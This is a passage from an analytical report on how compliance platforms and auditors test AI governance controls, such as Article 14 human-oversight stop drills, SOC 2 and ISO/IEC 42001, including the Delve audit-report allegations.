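A threshold is harder to choose for AI than for ordinary security. Drata requires passwords on Amazon's cloud service to have at least 14 characters and access keys to be replaced before they are 90 days old. Such numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but they mean the same thing at every company. Article 14 sets no time limit for halting an AI system, and the right limit depends on the system. If a credit model decides ten applications a minute, it makes 50 more decisions if halting it takes five minutes and 300 if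 it takes thirty. A five-minute limit would be far too long for software that trades shares, and needlessly strict for a model that sorts applications overnight for staff to read in the morning.

Yearly checks suit budgets and the annual audit cycle. The Cloud Security Alliance, in its auditing guidelines for companies that use AI, has auditors confirm that an independent assessment takes place at least once a year. But a drill in January proves little about a new model that the company switches to in March. A better rule for the stop button would be to repeat the drill after every significant change, and at least once a year. This costs more and requires somebody to decide which changes are significant.

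Clients usually have a say in scope and exceptions. They need one, since a company that only buys AI shouldn't have to produce records of training a model. *Introducing NIST AI RMF* (Kuan and Duman, 2024) explains that Vanta's customers can switch off irrelevant risk scenarios and change how they show that they meet an item. Drata's *Framework Readiness (New Experience)* says that its readiness calculation leaves out requirements a client marks as out of scope. The danger is that a client can then raise its percentage by excluding a requirement it fails. ISO/IEC 42001 partly guards against this by requiring a Statement of Applicability, in which the company must justify each control it includes or leaves out. A reader who wants to know what a score omits should ask for that document.

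The last choice is the type of evidence. Almost any company can upload a document, and a document can include explanations that a log can't. A log that the system produced is harder to edit afterwards and records what happened instead of what somebody planned. For the drill, the log should come from the credit system, because a meeting note with the words "drill successful" leaves out how long the halt took and what happened to the applications in progress.

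### Why software-run tests win

Compliance platforms became popular because collecting evidence by hand is tedious. In *AI Trust OS*, Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) estimate that it takes more than 100 person-hours per audit cycle, much of it spent on screenshots of cloud settings. Their design for a compliance platform uses "probes", small programs that log in to a service with read-only access and check its settings. In a demonstration, individual probes took 0.6 to 2.1 seconds.

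A vendor can write such a test once and apply the same rule to every client daily at almost no cost. The test can also be better than the manual check it replaces, because software can list all of a company's accounts and find the few that lack two-factor login, while an auditor reviewing screenshots would probably miss them.

A credit model has no setting that shows whether a human can stop it safely. Bandara and colleagues argue that the first generation of platforms, including Vanta and Drata, works well for infrastructure with clear settings, but that AI systems have no equivalent interface to query, and part of their risk lies in behaviour that somebody has to test actively. A vendor who still wants an automatic test has to check something related that software can read.

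Drata's help centre lists more than a hundred numbered tests, and most of them inspect settings or company records. Some are direct measurements, such as whether a disk is encrypted. Others check a stand-in:

- The test for vulnerability scanning verifies an active connection to a scanning system. As further evidence, Drata recommends the completed scans from the last four quarters.
- The test for an independent board of directors checks whether the company has saved the directors' biographies.
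- A control on disposing of sensitive paper has a test that passes if the company has an Information Security Policy that is still in date, according to Drata's *Test 143*. An office could pass it while throwing customer files into an ordinary bin.

Drata's closest control to a stop drill is the Incident Response Test, in which staff rehearse responding to a security incident. Drata's *Are Your Controls Ready?* lists it among the controls that can appear as "READY" once the client attaches a policy, even though auditors will expect a record of the rehearsal. Drata deserves some credit for publishing the list, but a manager who looks only at the dashboard could believe that staff had rehearsed when they had only written a plan.

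### One result, several frameworks

The second attraction of software-run tests is that one result can count many times. Vanta describes the aim as letting teams reuse controls, screenshots, logs and policies without doing the work twice. Bandara and colleagues document how a platform can do this:

1. A probe fetches the settings of an outside service.
2. The platform converts them into a result (pass, fail or untested) and stores it with the time of the check.
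3. The result updates a control. A separate table, called ControlMapping, links each control to the matching requirements in SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and other frameworks.
4. The platform updates every linked requirement. If the result is a failure, it also creates a task for each one.

Suppose a vendor's table contains these three rows:

| Control | Framework | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
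| Human oversight | EU AI Act | Article 14 |
| Human oversight | NIST framework | Govern 3.2, responsibilities for overseeing AI |
| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles and responsibilities for AI |

If the control's only test is the yearly policy review, one click on "Approve" turns all three green. The policy may well be enough for the two items on responsibilities, but it isn't enough for Article 14, and the table records all three links the same way. Bandara and colleagues describe no field for the type of relationship, so a mapper's careful "intersects with" is lost at this point.

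Reuse also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of missing a broken stop button. If four frameworks each had their own independent test, the chance that all four would miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%. If they share one test, the chance is still 30%, so four passes give a buyer no more evidence than one.

In the demonstration by Bandara and colleagues, a company called Acme Financial Services keeps records of its AI applications' activity in a logging service called LangSmith. A probe scanned 2,847 of these records for personal data and found 43 email addresses, 19 phone numbers and 112 full names, among other things. The platform recorded this as a critical failure under clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, on monitoring performance, and Article 14 of the AI Act. Personal data in logs is a privacy problem, but Article 14 is about human oversight.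 If Acme removed the data and fixed the probe's other findings, its entry for Article 14 would presumably pass, even though nobody had checked whether a person could stop the company's chatbot.

In this design, the mistake can spread further. A language model turns passed results into documents, including summaries for the AI Act's conformity assessment, under an instruction to rely only on the "verified evidence" supplied. A public web page shows passed controls to buyers. The reader then sees a statement about human oversight, with no sign that it is based on a scan for email addresses. The demonstration shows that the system runs, but Bandara and colleagues did not evaluate whether the probes match the laws they represent. The results for the eight connected services also add up to five critical findings, while the reported total is four.

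### How the green ticks add up

In Drata, a control is ready when all the evidence attached to it is valid and the client has given any approval the control requires. A requirement is ready when all its controls are. Drata shows the outcome as a green checkmark or a red X.

These rules have two odd consequences. First, extra evidence can only make a control harder to pass. A lender that attaches just an oversight policy is ready once it publishes the policy. If it also attaches a record of its stop drill, it can fail when that record expires. Second, an uploaded file counts as valid until its renewal date, whatever it contains. A report that staff failed to stop the credit model would count as valid evidence until it expired, unless the control also required approval and the approver read the report and rejected it.

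A strict test in a widely shared control causes the opposite problem. Drata warns that SOC 2 readiness can fall to 0% when a client measures it by requirement, even if many individual controls are ready, because one failing control blocks every requirement linked to it. (By default the platform counts controls instead.) If a vendor added a stop drill to a control shared by five frameworks, a client that failed the drill would see a failure in all five. Clients would complain, and the vendor would have a commercial reason to make the drill optional. This incentive follows from the design, though none of the vendors describes such a case.

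### What a clean sample proves

Some tests look at a sample instead of everything. Suppose an auditor picks 25 access reviews (checks that each person's access to a system is still appropriate) and finds that the company carried out all 25 properly. The company may still have failed to do others. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

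(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 items this gives about 11%, so even if all 25 sampled reviews were done, the test can't rule out that the company neglects one review in ten.

| Items checked, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A yearly stop drill tests the halt only once, so the result alone proves almost nothing about how often the halt would fail. Engineers also know how the stop button works, and a mechanism that worked once will usually work again if nobody changes it. Because this confidence comes from knowing the mechanism, the company should be able to explain it.

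The formula assumes that the auditor draws the items at random from everything the conclusion covers and judges each one correctly. Access reviews fit these assumptions well because the company has a complete list of them, each was either done or not, and last year's list no longer changes. The bound does not hold if the client picks the 25 items. When software can read the whole list, the bound is unnecessary, which is a strong argument for automation.

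Sampling works much less well for a model's behaviour. Nobody has a list of the applications a credit model will receive next year, and 25 test cases an engineer makes up are not a random sample of them. People who want to cheat the model will search for the inputs on which it fails. The vendor may also replace the model next month, and the sample would cover only the old version.

A random sample can also miss a failure that affects only a small group. Suppose the model wrongly rejects every applicant with a foreign address, and such applicants are 2% of the total. A random sample of 25 has a 60% chance of including none of them (0.98^25). The 11% bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is only 2%, but it wouldn't show that the model always fails for one group. An auditor who suspects this has to sample that group separately.

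Random sampling works for decisions already made. An auditor can draw 59 past cases in which a loan officer overrode the model and check that the lending system followed the officer each time. If all 59 pass, the failure rate for overrides in that period was probably below 5%.

### What the platforms publish for AI

The number of controls that vendors advertise for ISO/IEC 42001 is a poor indicator of what they check. Vanta advertises 70 new controls for the standard. Drata's guide *Ready for ISO 42001?* counts 38 of the platform's controls as mapped to it, but Drata's *Example Evidence for Not Monitored Controls (ISO 42001)* lists 53, and it covers only controls that the software doesn't monitor. Drata's two counts can't both be right. The standard's Annex A has 38 controls, so the guide may have counted those instead of Drata's own, or it may be out of date.

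Of the 53 unmonitored controls, 24 are specific to AI, on subjects such as bias, risk tolerance and impact assessment. The client uploads evidence for these by hand. Automation therefore covers the security work around an AI system much better than the AI system itself. Secureframe, another platform, also combines automated tests with tests that rely on uploads, and lets clients write their own.

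Vanta launched its product for the NIST framework in January 2024 with 60 pre-built requirements. Kuan and Duman describe the contents as dozens of existing tests, ten new risk scenarios and more than 40 requests for documents. Their example is an item under Govern, that teams are committed to a culture that considers and communicates risk. A client meets it with "an internal policy commitment to fostering a safety-first culture", which is evidence only that someone wrote the commitment. Culture is hard to test, but a staff survey or a record of how managers handled the last few warnings would give some evidence of it.

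Published guidance on human oversight differs in a way that matters for Article 14:

- Drata's control DCF-810, "Human Oversight over AI Systems", suggests a policy or procedures, evidence of an approval workflow, and records such as human review logs, tickets or monitoring dashboards. It doesn't mention a stop drill.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, writing about companies that use somebody else's AI, expects an auditor to begin with procedures for reviewing AI decisions, escalation paths and override records.
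- Sprinto, also a compliance platform, wants training records and records of drills in which staff "practice overrides or emergency stops", along with periodic reviews of whether oversight works.

Of the three, only Sprinto's list includes a drill that would reveal a broken stop button before an emergency. But the list is advice to clients, and doesn't establish that Sprinto's software withholds a pass when there has been no drill. The Alliance's override records are better evidence than a policy because they show people intervening. A company with no overrides has no such records, whether because its model is excellent or because its staff never question it. Drata's examples could include equally good evidence, such as detailed review logs, or little more than a policy, though Drata tells clients that auditors may request more.

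The sources disagree on which control in the standard covers human oversight. The Cloud Security Alliance places it at A.8.4, while Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an unofficial list, places it at A.9.2 and lists A.8.4 as incident management. A client who sees "human oversight" beside a control number on a dashboard should look the number up in the standard itself.

### Fixed tests or judgement

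A fixed test lets buyers compare companies, because two companies that pass it have shown the same thing. A small firm can afford to run the test, and a vendor or auditor can't quietly relax it for a favoured client. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) goes much further, proposing automatic "gates" with numerical thresholds that determine whether a model moves towards release or goes back. Developers would set the thresholds before seeing the results, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards to get a pass. The proposal still lacks evidence that the gates reduce harm.

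Another argument for pass-or-fail tests is speed. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that occasional, document-based audits can't keep up with AI agents that change constantly and act without waiting for a person. They propose converting evidence from many tools into pass-or-fail results and combining these continuously, from single claims up to whole organisations. This would catch a control that stops working between audits, but it would also spread errors from a badly chosen test faster.

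Lupo and colleagues say a control should be adequate for the risk, effective in operation and sustainable at a reasonable cost. Software can often measure whether a control operates, and a vendor can estimate the cost. But a fixed test can't settle whether a control is adequate, because that depends on what the AI system does and whom it could hurt, so somebody has to judge. A yearly policy review may be adequate for a tool that suggests meeting times, but not for one that refuses people loans.

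Vendors accept this in principle. Vanta's *ISO 42001:2023 controls* tells clients to start from a shared understanding of risk instead of the control list, recommends stronger oversight for high-stakes systems, and warns about "controls that exist only on paper". But expert judgement is expensive, two experts may disagree, and a company that pays for the judgement may shop around for a lenient expert.

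The stop drill shows how this work could sensibly be divided. The vendor can set the method: staff get no warning, the time comes from the system's own log, and a halt that corrupts unfinished applications counts as a failure. Somebody who understands the lender's system then chooses the time limit and writes down the reason for it before the drill. If the limit is five minutes and the halt takes seven, the lender fails, even if someone could easily argue afterwards that seven was fine.

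## How auditors come to use the vendor's controls

When a vendor writes the controls, the auditor still has to judge whether they suit the company being audited. AI auditing is too new to show how well auditors do this, so the best evidence comes from SOC 2, the security report that American software companies show to their customers. Compliance platforms have reshaped the market for these reports, and the accountants who sign them spent much of 2026 dealing with the consequences.

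### What the accountant signs

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A CPA who is independent of the client examines its controls over customer data and gives an opinion on them, not a pass mark. Vendors sell "SOC 2 compliance", but accountants never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 feature in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy.

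The reports come in two types. According to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, the auditor examines the design of the controls for Type 1 and their operation over a period for Type 2. Suppose a company that sells credit-scoring software to banks has a rule that employees who leave lose their access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if people followed it. For Type 2, the auditor also checks when each person who left during the period lost access.

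Auditors use the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria as the benchmarks for their opinions. The current version has 61 criteria, according to *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a guide from the compliance platform Secureframe. Every SOC 2 report must cover the 33 on security. The other 28 concern availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and clients add these categories depending on what they have promised their customers.

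Under each criterion, the AICPA lists *points of focus*, which are characteristics an auditor may consider when judging whether the client's controls meet the criterion. The controls need not address every point, as the accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The client and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself. When the AICPA last revised this material, it updated the points of focus but did not change the criteria (EY, 2022).

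SOC 2 therefore has no official list of controls. The client chooses its own, and the auditor must judge whether they are good enough. An anonymous critic of one platform, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, sets out who normally writes each part of the report:

| Part of the report | Content | Normal writer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | Scope of the work and the opinion | Auditor |
| Management's assertion | A signed statement that the client's account is accurate | Client, usually from the auditor's template |
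| System description | The product, its suppliers and its security measures | Client |
| Controls and tests | Each control, how the auditor tested it and the result | Client for the controls, auditor for the tests and results |
| Other information | Anything the client wants to add, such as why a control failed | Client |

This arrangement complicates the advice to check which criteria an auditor used. The criteria in a SOC 2 report are always the AICPA's, even if the auditor worked from a vendor's list throughout. A reader has to look at the controls and tests to see whether the auditor used such a list.

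### Where the auditor's own work stops

A platform can supply nearly everything the client is supposed to write, including a list of controls that the vendor has already mapped to the criteria, policies, and text for the system description. It also collects the evidence. Most tool providers aren't CPA firms and can't sign the opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to which they refer clients. *Thoropass*, a promotional profile from YesPress, describes how Thoropass runs its own CPA firm alongside its software.

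None of this prevents a proper audit. The trouble starts during planning, when the auditor decides what to test.

For example, the current criterion on change management, CC8.1, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. A platform might offer the control "a second engineer approves every code change before release", with a test that checks whether the code repository blocks unapproved changes. For an ordinary web product, that covers most of the risk.

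At the credit-scoring company, by contrast, engineers retrain the model every month on new loan data and load the new version from a storage folder. This doesn't change any code, so nobody has to approve it. The test passes every day, even though the most important part of the product changes twelve times a year without review.

An auditor who starts from the criterion asks what kinds of changes the company makes and soon learns about the retraining, while one who starts from the vendor's list asks only whether a second engineer approved the code. Either auditor can cite CC8.1 in the report and record no exceptions.

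An auditor stops deriving tests independently when they start the audit plan from the vendor's list instead of from the criterion and the client's own risks. Even careful work doesn't help much after that. The auditor can draw a random sample of code changes, inspect every approval and document it all properly, and still never learn that the model changes every month.

Some auditors may take a further shortcut and accept the platform's green tick as the test result. They then depend on the vendor's definition of an approval and on the vendor's software working correctly. An auditor can catch errors in the tick by picking a few changes, looking them up directly in the repository and checking whether the platform recorded them accurately. An omission from the control list is harder to find, because no record on the platform points to it.

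### Fees and referrals

Starting from the criteria takes time. If an auditor receives $5,000 for a report and an hour of staff time costs the firm $125, the fee covers 40 hours. Planning, review and writing might take 15 of them, leaving 25 hours for perhaps 80 controls, or about 19 minutes each. That is enough time to confirm that a setting is switched on, but not to find out how a client retrains its model.

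These numbers are invented, but accountants do complain of the pressure. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures" and that tool providers dominate the search results for SOC 2 services. Some providers promise results within weeks or even hours, so a client may reach the auditor with a price and a date in mind.

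Referrals add a different kind of pressure. If one platform sends an audit firm 80% of its clients, rejecting that platform's standard controls could put 80% of the firm's income at risk, whereas a dispute over weak controls with a client the firm found itself risks only one fee. The firm therefore has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

In the same feature, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes the result as reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The feature contains no count of bad reports, and the accountants it quotes work for firms that compete with the cheap providers. Linton also worries that tool providers will move into financial audits next. So the warning is partly an attempt to protect the profession's business. But the AICPA followed it with measures aimed at its own members, who gain nothing from extra scrutiny.

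### What the AICPA tells auditors and their reviewers

The first measure was guidance on professional ethics in April 2026. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements between auditors and tool providers that can threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow the standards. They include:

- a package in which the tool provider sets the examination fee or can change it alone;
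- a deadline that leaves no room for the auditor's judgement about scope, risk and evidence;
- a contractual right for the tool provider to observe the audit or sit in on meetings with the client;
- a charge to the auditor for access to the evidence;
- a "non-disparagement" clause that stops the auditor from telling the client about problems;
- heavy reliance on one tool provider for introductions, whether or not money changes hands.

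The AICPA lets auditors base their fee partly on the time they save by knowing a platform well, as long as they set the fee themselves. They are still responsible for the platform's advertising, and may be breaking the profession's code if a vendor promises a "100% pass rate" on their behalf.

When a vendor owns or is closely tied to an audit firm, the two may belong to the same network, in which case the auditor must weigh the vendor's interests and relationships with clients. If the vendor is also a "responsible party", the attestation standards' term for whoever answers for the subject of the examination, the auditor must be independent of the vendor too. Thoropass assigns an auditor on the first day, which helps clients learn early if their evidence is unsuitable. But this closeness becomes a problem when the auditor wants to reject a control that the vendor sells to all its clients.

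The guidance has no numerical limits. A firm that depends on one platform for most of its work must identify the threat, decide whether it is significant, and either apply safeguards or give up the engagement. The first decision about the threat therefore falls to the firm, which has the most to lose.

Peer reviewers, accountants from other firms who inspect a firm's work, are supposed to catch the bad decisions. In May the AICPA told them what to look for. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that a firm's SOC 2 engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they fail to meet professional standards, if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are identical because the auditor didn't respond to each client's risks. Engagements can be nonconforming even if nobody faked anything.

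The AICPA also warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When the timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them. Some simple arithmetic shows why. A reviewer can spot copying only by drawing at least two copied files. If the reviewer draws n files at random from a large number, and a share s of them come from one template, the chance of this is:

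1 − (1 − s)^n − n × s × (1 − s)^(n − 1)

| Share of the firm's files from one template | 1 file | 2 files | 5 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 4% | 26% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 81% |
| 80% | 0% | 64% | 99% |

A reviewer who checks five files will usually catch a firm that copies most of its reports, but will usually miss one that copies a fifth of them. These figures depend on the reviewer recognising copying whenever the five files include two copies. Different client names and page breaks can hide the copying, but comparing the text by computer can avoid this problem.

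From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 practices and contact the lead reviewers early. A reviewer who finds nonconforming engagements can give the firm a worse report, and the firm may have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work. But firms normally undergo peer review every three years, so one that passed just before the new guidance may not be reviewed again until 2029.

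The Journal of Accountancy feature also mentions plans for a "SOC Quality Center" that would give participating firms a badge. Buyers might find the badge easier to use than peer-review reports, if the AICPA makes it hard to earn.

### The Delve allegations

SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted set of readers, so outsiders rarely see two from the same vendor side by side. A leak from Delve, a San Francisco compliance start-up, made that comparison possible. In late December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, telling them that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their audit reports and claiming that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026, DeepDelver, who claims to work for one of those clients, published an analysis of the leaked files.

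DeepDelver makes several accusations:

- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any auditor had seen evidence.
- Audit firms signed the reports without independent work.
- The platform gave clients ready-made records of board meetings and security exercises that never happened.
- For some employees who had done nothing, Delve marked training, background checks and device security as complete.

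Delve denies fabrication. In an email, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and told clients that "there is no impact to the validity of your audit report". He admitted that human error had exposed a document with links to what he called "draft audit reports". Delve later wrote in a blog post, according to Infinity Compliance, "We have never signed an audit report". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the company has also said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the alleged pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

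The best-known figure from the leak is DeepDelver's finding that 493 of 494 SOC 2 files contained the same sentence about a security program that scans devices. This shows that the system descriptions shared a template, but not that 493 whole reports were nearly identical. Using a template for this part breaks no rule if the description is true of each client.

The findings on test results are more serious. The files included 259 Type 2 reports. In every one, according to DeepDelver, the auditor concluded that a control on communicating staff changes "could not be tested" because the client had no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period.

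It is easy to believe that one small company had no significant changes in three months, but not that all 259 had none. Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of no significant changes, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95^259, or about two in a million. At 99%, it would still be only 7%.

Another of these conclusions doesn't fit its control, which requires the client to hold cybersecurity insurance. An auditor can test this by asking for the policy. All 259 reports concluded that the control could not be tested because the client had no cyber incidents, which someone wrote without looking at a policy. The sentence was missing the same word in every report.

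One possible innocent explanation is that the files were drafts with placeholder text that the auditors later replaced with their own findings. DeepDelver replies that some drafts already contained the verdict, tests and results before the client had described its system, and that audit firms signed the same template. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could settle the dispute. If the wording changed and the working papers record real tests, Delve's practice was careless. If the signed reports have the same 259 conclusions, the auditors signed statements that can't all be true.

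The signing auditor is responsible for the opinion, as Delve says, but that doesn't show who wrote the conclusions. An auditor who accepted a vendor's conclusions would have failed in the way the AICPA describes.

DeepDelver's anonymous post is angry, not neutral. In it, DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and stayed silent when software gave buyers false answers based on them. Because this admission is embarrassing, it makes the account of how clients behaved more believable, but it doesn't prove what Delve's managers knew. The list of affected clients also needs caution, because Infinity Compliance reports that the software company Lovable, which DeepDelver names repeatedly, has stated that it isn't a Delve customer.

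Technology firms soon began distancing themselves from Delve, according to *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc. In a statement on 4 April, Delve said that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had kept it from commenting earlier. Delve has also parted ways with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which removed it from its directory, Infinity Compliance reports. These are business decisions by companies with reputations to protect, not findings by a court, regulator or accountancy board that the allegations are true.

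The price in DeepDelver's account could have alerted any client. Delve reportedly lowered it from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, and the lower price included a SOC 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 certification (its counterpart for information security management) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, the testers would earn $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the client got only an automated scan.

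### Templates without fraud

Much of what looks suspicious in the leaked reports also occurs in honest ones. The two differ in which parts recur from one report to the next and in what the auditor did before signing.

| What recurs across clients | Ordinary reason | When it becomes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Management's assertion | Auditors hand out a standard text | Management signs without checking that it is true |
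| System description | The platform supplies a form | It describes security measures the client doesn't have |
| Control list | Clients use the same cloud services and face similar risks | It omits a risk of this client's, such as monthly retraining |
| Tests and sample sizes | Similar controls call for similar tests | The auditor never considered the client's own risks |
| Test results | Many companies really do pass | Somebody wrote the result before seeing evidence |
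| Records of events | Minutes often follow a standard layout | The meeting never took place |

An invented meeting, or a prewritten test result that the auditor never checked, is a false statement to the people who rely on the report. The other problems in the table can arise from haste or ignorance. A small audit firm may believe in good faith that SOC 2 requires a vendor's 80 controls, because all its clients bring the same list. These honest shortcuts matter more than fraud in spreading vendor standards, because few people will notice them, while a scandal may drive customers away from the vendor involved.

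Identical tests alone don't prove that an auditor even took a shortcut. If two start-ups run the same login service with the same settings, an auditor should probably test it the same way for both. It would be stranger if a payroll processor and a company that sells credit models had the same risk assessment.

### What automation does better

If DeepDelver is right, the Delve case is weak evidence against automation, because Delve used hardly any. Most of its "integrations" were allegedly forms where clients uploaded screenshots by hand. The Journal of Accountancy feature acknowledges that CPAs can pull data directly from a client's systems when a platform really connects to them.

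Fuller data can also strengthen the auditor's conclusions, even when some accounts are missing. Suppose a company has 500 user accounts, and the platform checks 480 of them for two-factor login and finds that all pass. The other 20 belong to contractors and are in a system that nobody connected to the platform. Even if all 20 fail, the failure rate is only 4%. A traditional random sample of 25 accounts with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most about 11%.

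But the auditor has to know about the 20 accounts, and a dashboard that shows 480 passes out of 480 looks complete. To find the missing accounts, the auditor can compare the dashboard's list with one from another source, such as payroll or the contractors' invoices. This takes an hour or two and is a much better use of an auditor's time than looking at screenshots.

The other argument is about cost. Vendors say they make SOC 2 accessible to more companies, which is plausible for small firms. A start-up with six employees might otherwise have no audit, or write its own control list and forget to remove access for people who leave. A list from a vendor that has seen hundreds of audits will probably be better. Delve's salespeople reportedly promised ten hours of work instead of hundreds, and Thoropass customers report audits up to 60% faster, according to the promotional profile. Neither number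 comes from an independent measurement.

Vendors' lists of controls help most at companies with ordinary risks and little expertise, where auditors also have the least need to depart from them. A company whose main product is an AI model differs more from the typical customer the vendor wrote the list for. Its auditor should expect to add controls, and a fee based on the typical customer won't cover that work.

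### New criteria, with AI in the guidance

The AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page dates the proposal to revise the Trust Services Criteria to 28 October 2026. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that, if the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Clients and auditors may adopt them earlier.

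The draft cuts the 61 criteria to 50. The whole reduction is in security, which falls from 33 to 20 even though its change management series grows from one criterion to three. Availability and confidentiality gain one criterion each. The AICPA addresses AI in new points of focus rather than in a separate criterion. These cover AI governance, monitoring of models, manipulation of prompts, poisoned data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. According to a count Fitzgerald cites, 17 of the 50 criteria have AI language under them, including 12 in security.

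Because these are points of focus, a client can leave one out and still meet the criterion. This flexibility makes sense, since many companies that need a SOC 2 report don't train models and would have no use for a required control on training data. But it also leaves the important decisions to whoever writes the controls. The AICPA is still developing guidance on applying the criteria to AI components, so platforms may have AI controls ready before auditors have official instructions for judging them.

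A vendor can make two mistakes when turning AI points of focus into controls. If it includes every one, clients will mistake guidance for requirements and do work that SOC 2 doesn't require. If it leaves most of them out to keep the product simple, the credit-scoring company may get a clean report even though nobody asked how it monitors its model. An auditor can correct either mistake by going back to the criterion.

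Every vendor will also have to redo its crosswalk. Access controls move from CC6 to CC5, for example, and some old criteria have no direct successor. The AICPA hasn't published an official crosswalk from the old criteria to the draft. Fitzgerald offers one but advises readers to "treat any mapping you see, including this one, as an interpretation".

New criteria won't by themselves make auditors plan their own tests. *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, by the security vendor Bright Defense, explains that a separate set of rules, the attestation standards, governs how auditors plan, gather evidence and report. The AICPA is revising those too, and invited comments until 30 June on two drafts from February and March, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Bright Defense says the drafts concentrate on how auditors assess risk and evaluate evidence.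 If so, they are more relevant to the credit-scoring example than the new AI language is, because an auditor who has to assess the client's risks properly will find the monthly retraining even under the old criteria.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also asking for comments on its criteria for the system description. The description matters for AI products because, if it never mentions the model, readers of the report have no reason to ask why nobody tested it. The AICPA is also piloting an AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

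*AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that Christina Ho, a former member of the board that oversees audits of American public companies, believes the AICPA should hear more from technology companies as auditing standards evolve. Ho now works at Oath Verified. Her argument has some merit, because tool providers know better than most accountants what software can and can't read from a client's systems. They can give the AICPA that information without deciding what counts as enough evidence.

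### What carries over to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that want independent confirmation of their AI governance more often get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 than obtain a SOC 2 report that includes AI controls. The certifiers don't have to be accountants, so the AICPA's ethics code and peer reviews generally don't apply to them. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, supervise them instead.

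An accreditation body assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial. Its assessors examine the certifier's procedures and files and watch some of its audits. They work mainly from two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers all bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI.

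Some of these rules address the same problems as the AICPA's guidance. A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems, because it would then be auditing its own advice. It also may not market its services as linked to a consultancy's, or suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if the client uses a particular consultancy. A compliance platform that only stores evidence probably isn't a consultancy under these rules, but a vendor that writes the client's policies, risk assessment and list of applicable controls looks much more like one.

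Watching a live audit is a better check than reading the audit file afterwards. An assessor in the room can see whether the auditor asks how the company retrains its model or just scrolls through a dashboard. But assessors attend only a few of a certifier's audits, and the certifier knows which ones.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives the auditor more to work from than SOC 2 does. It comes with its own list of controls, so a vendor has less freedom to decide which subjects they cover, though it still has plenty of freedom to decide what each control means in practice. The certifier has to judge whether the client's way of meeting a control suits the client's risks, and a certifier who sees the same platform every week can start accepting its approach out of habit, just as a CPA can. Referrals and low fees also influence certifiers in the same way as CPAs.

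Buyers, however, see less of an ISO audit than of a SOC 2 audit. A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists every control, the auditor's test and the result, so someone who reads two reports can notice that they match. An ISO certificate is usually a page or two with the company's name, the standard and the scope, and the detailed audit report normally stays between the certifier and the client. If a certifier copied its findings from one client to the next, buyers would have no way of noticing, and only the accreditation body could find out.

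Accreditation is also voluntary in most places. A business without it can issue a certificate that names ISO/IEC 42001, and the document may look much like a genuine one. DeepDelver's accusations extend to this market. Of the 575 leaked files, 81 concerned ISO/IEC 27001, and DeepDelver calls the firms behind Delve's reports "certification mills". These accusations, like those about SOC 2, are unproven. A buyer can at least check whether the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular, since a body accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI.

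## How contracts, insurance and law give a private control list force

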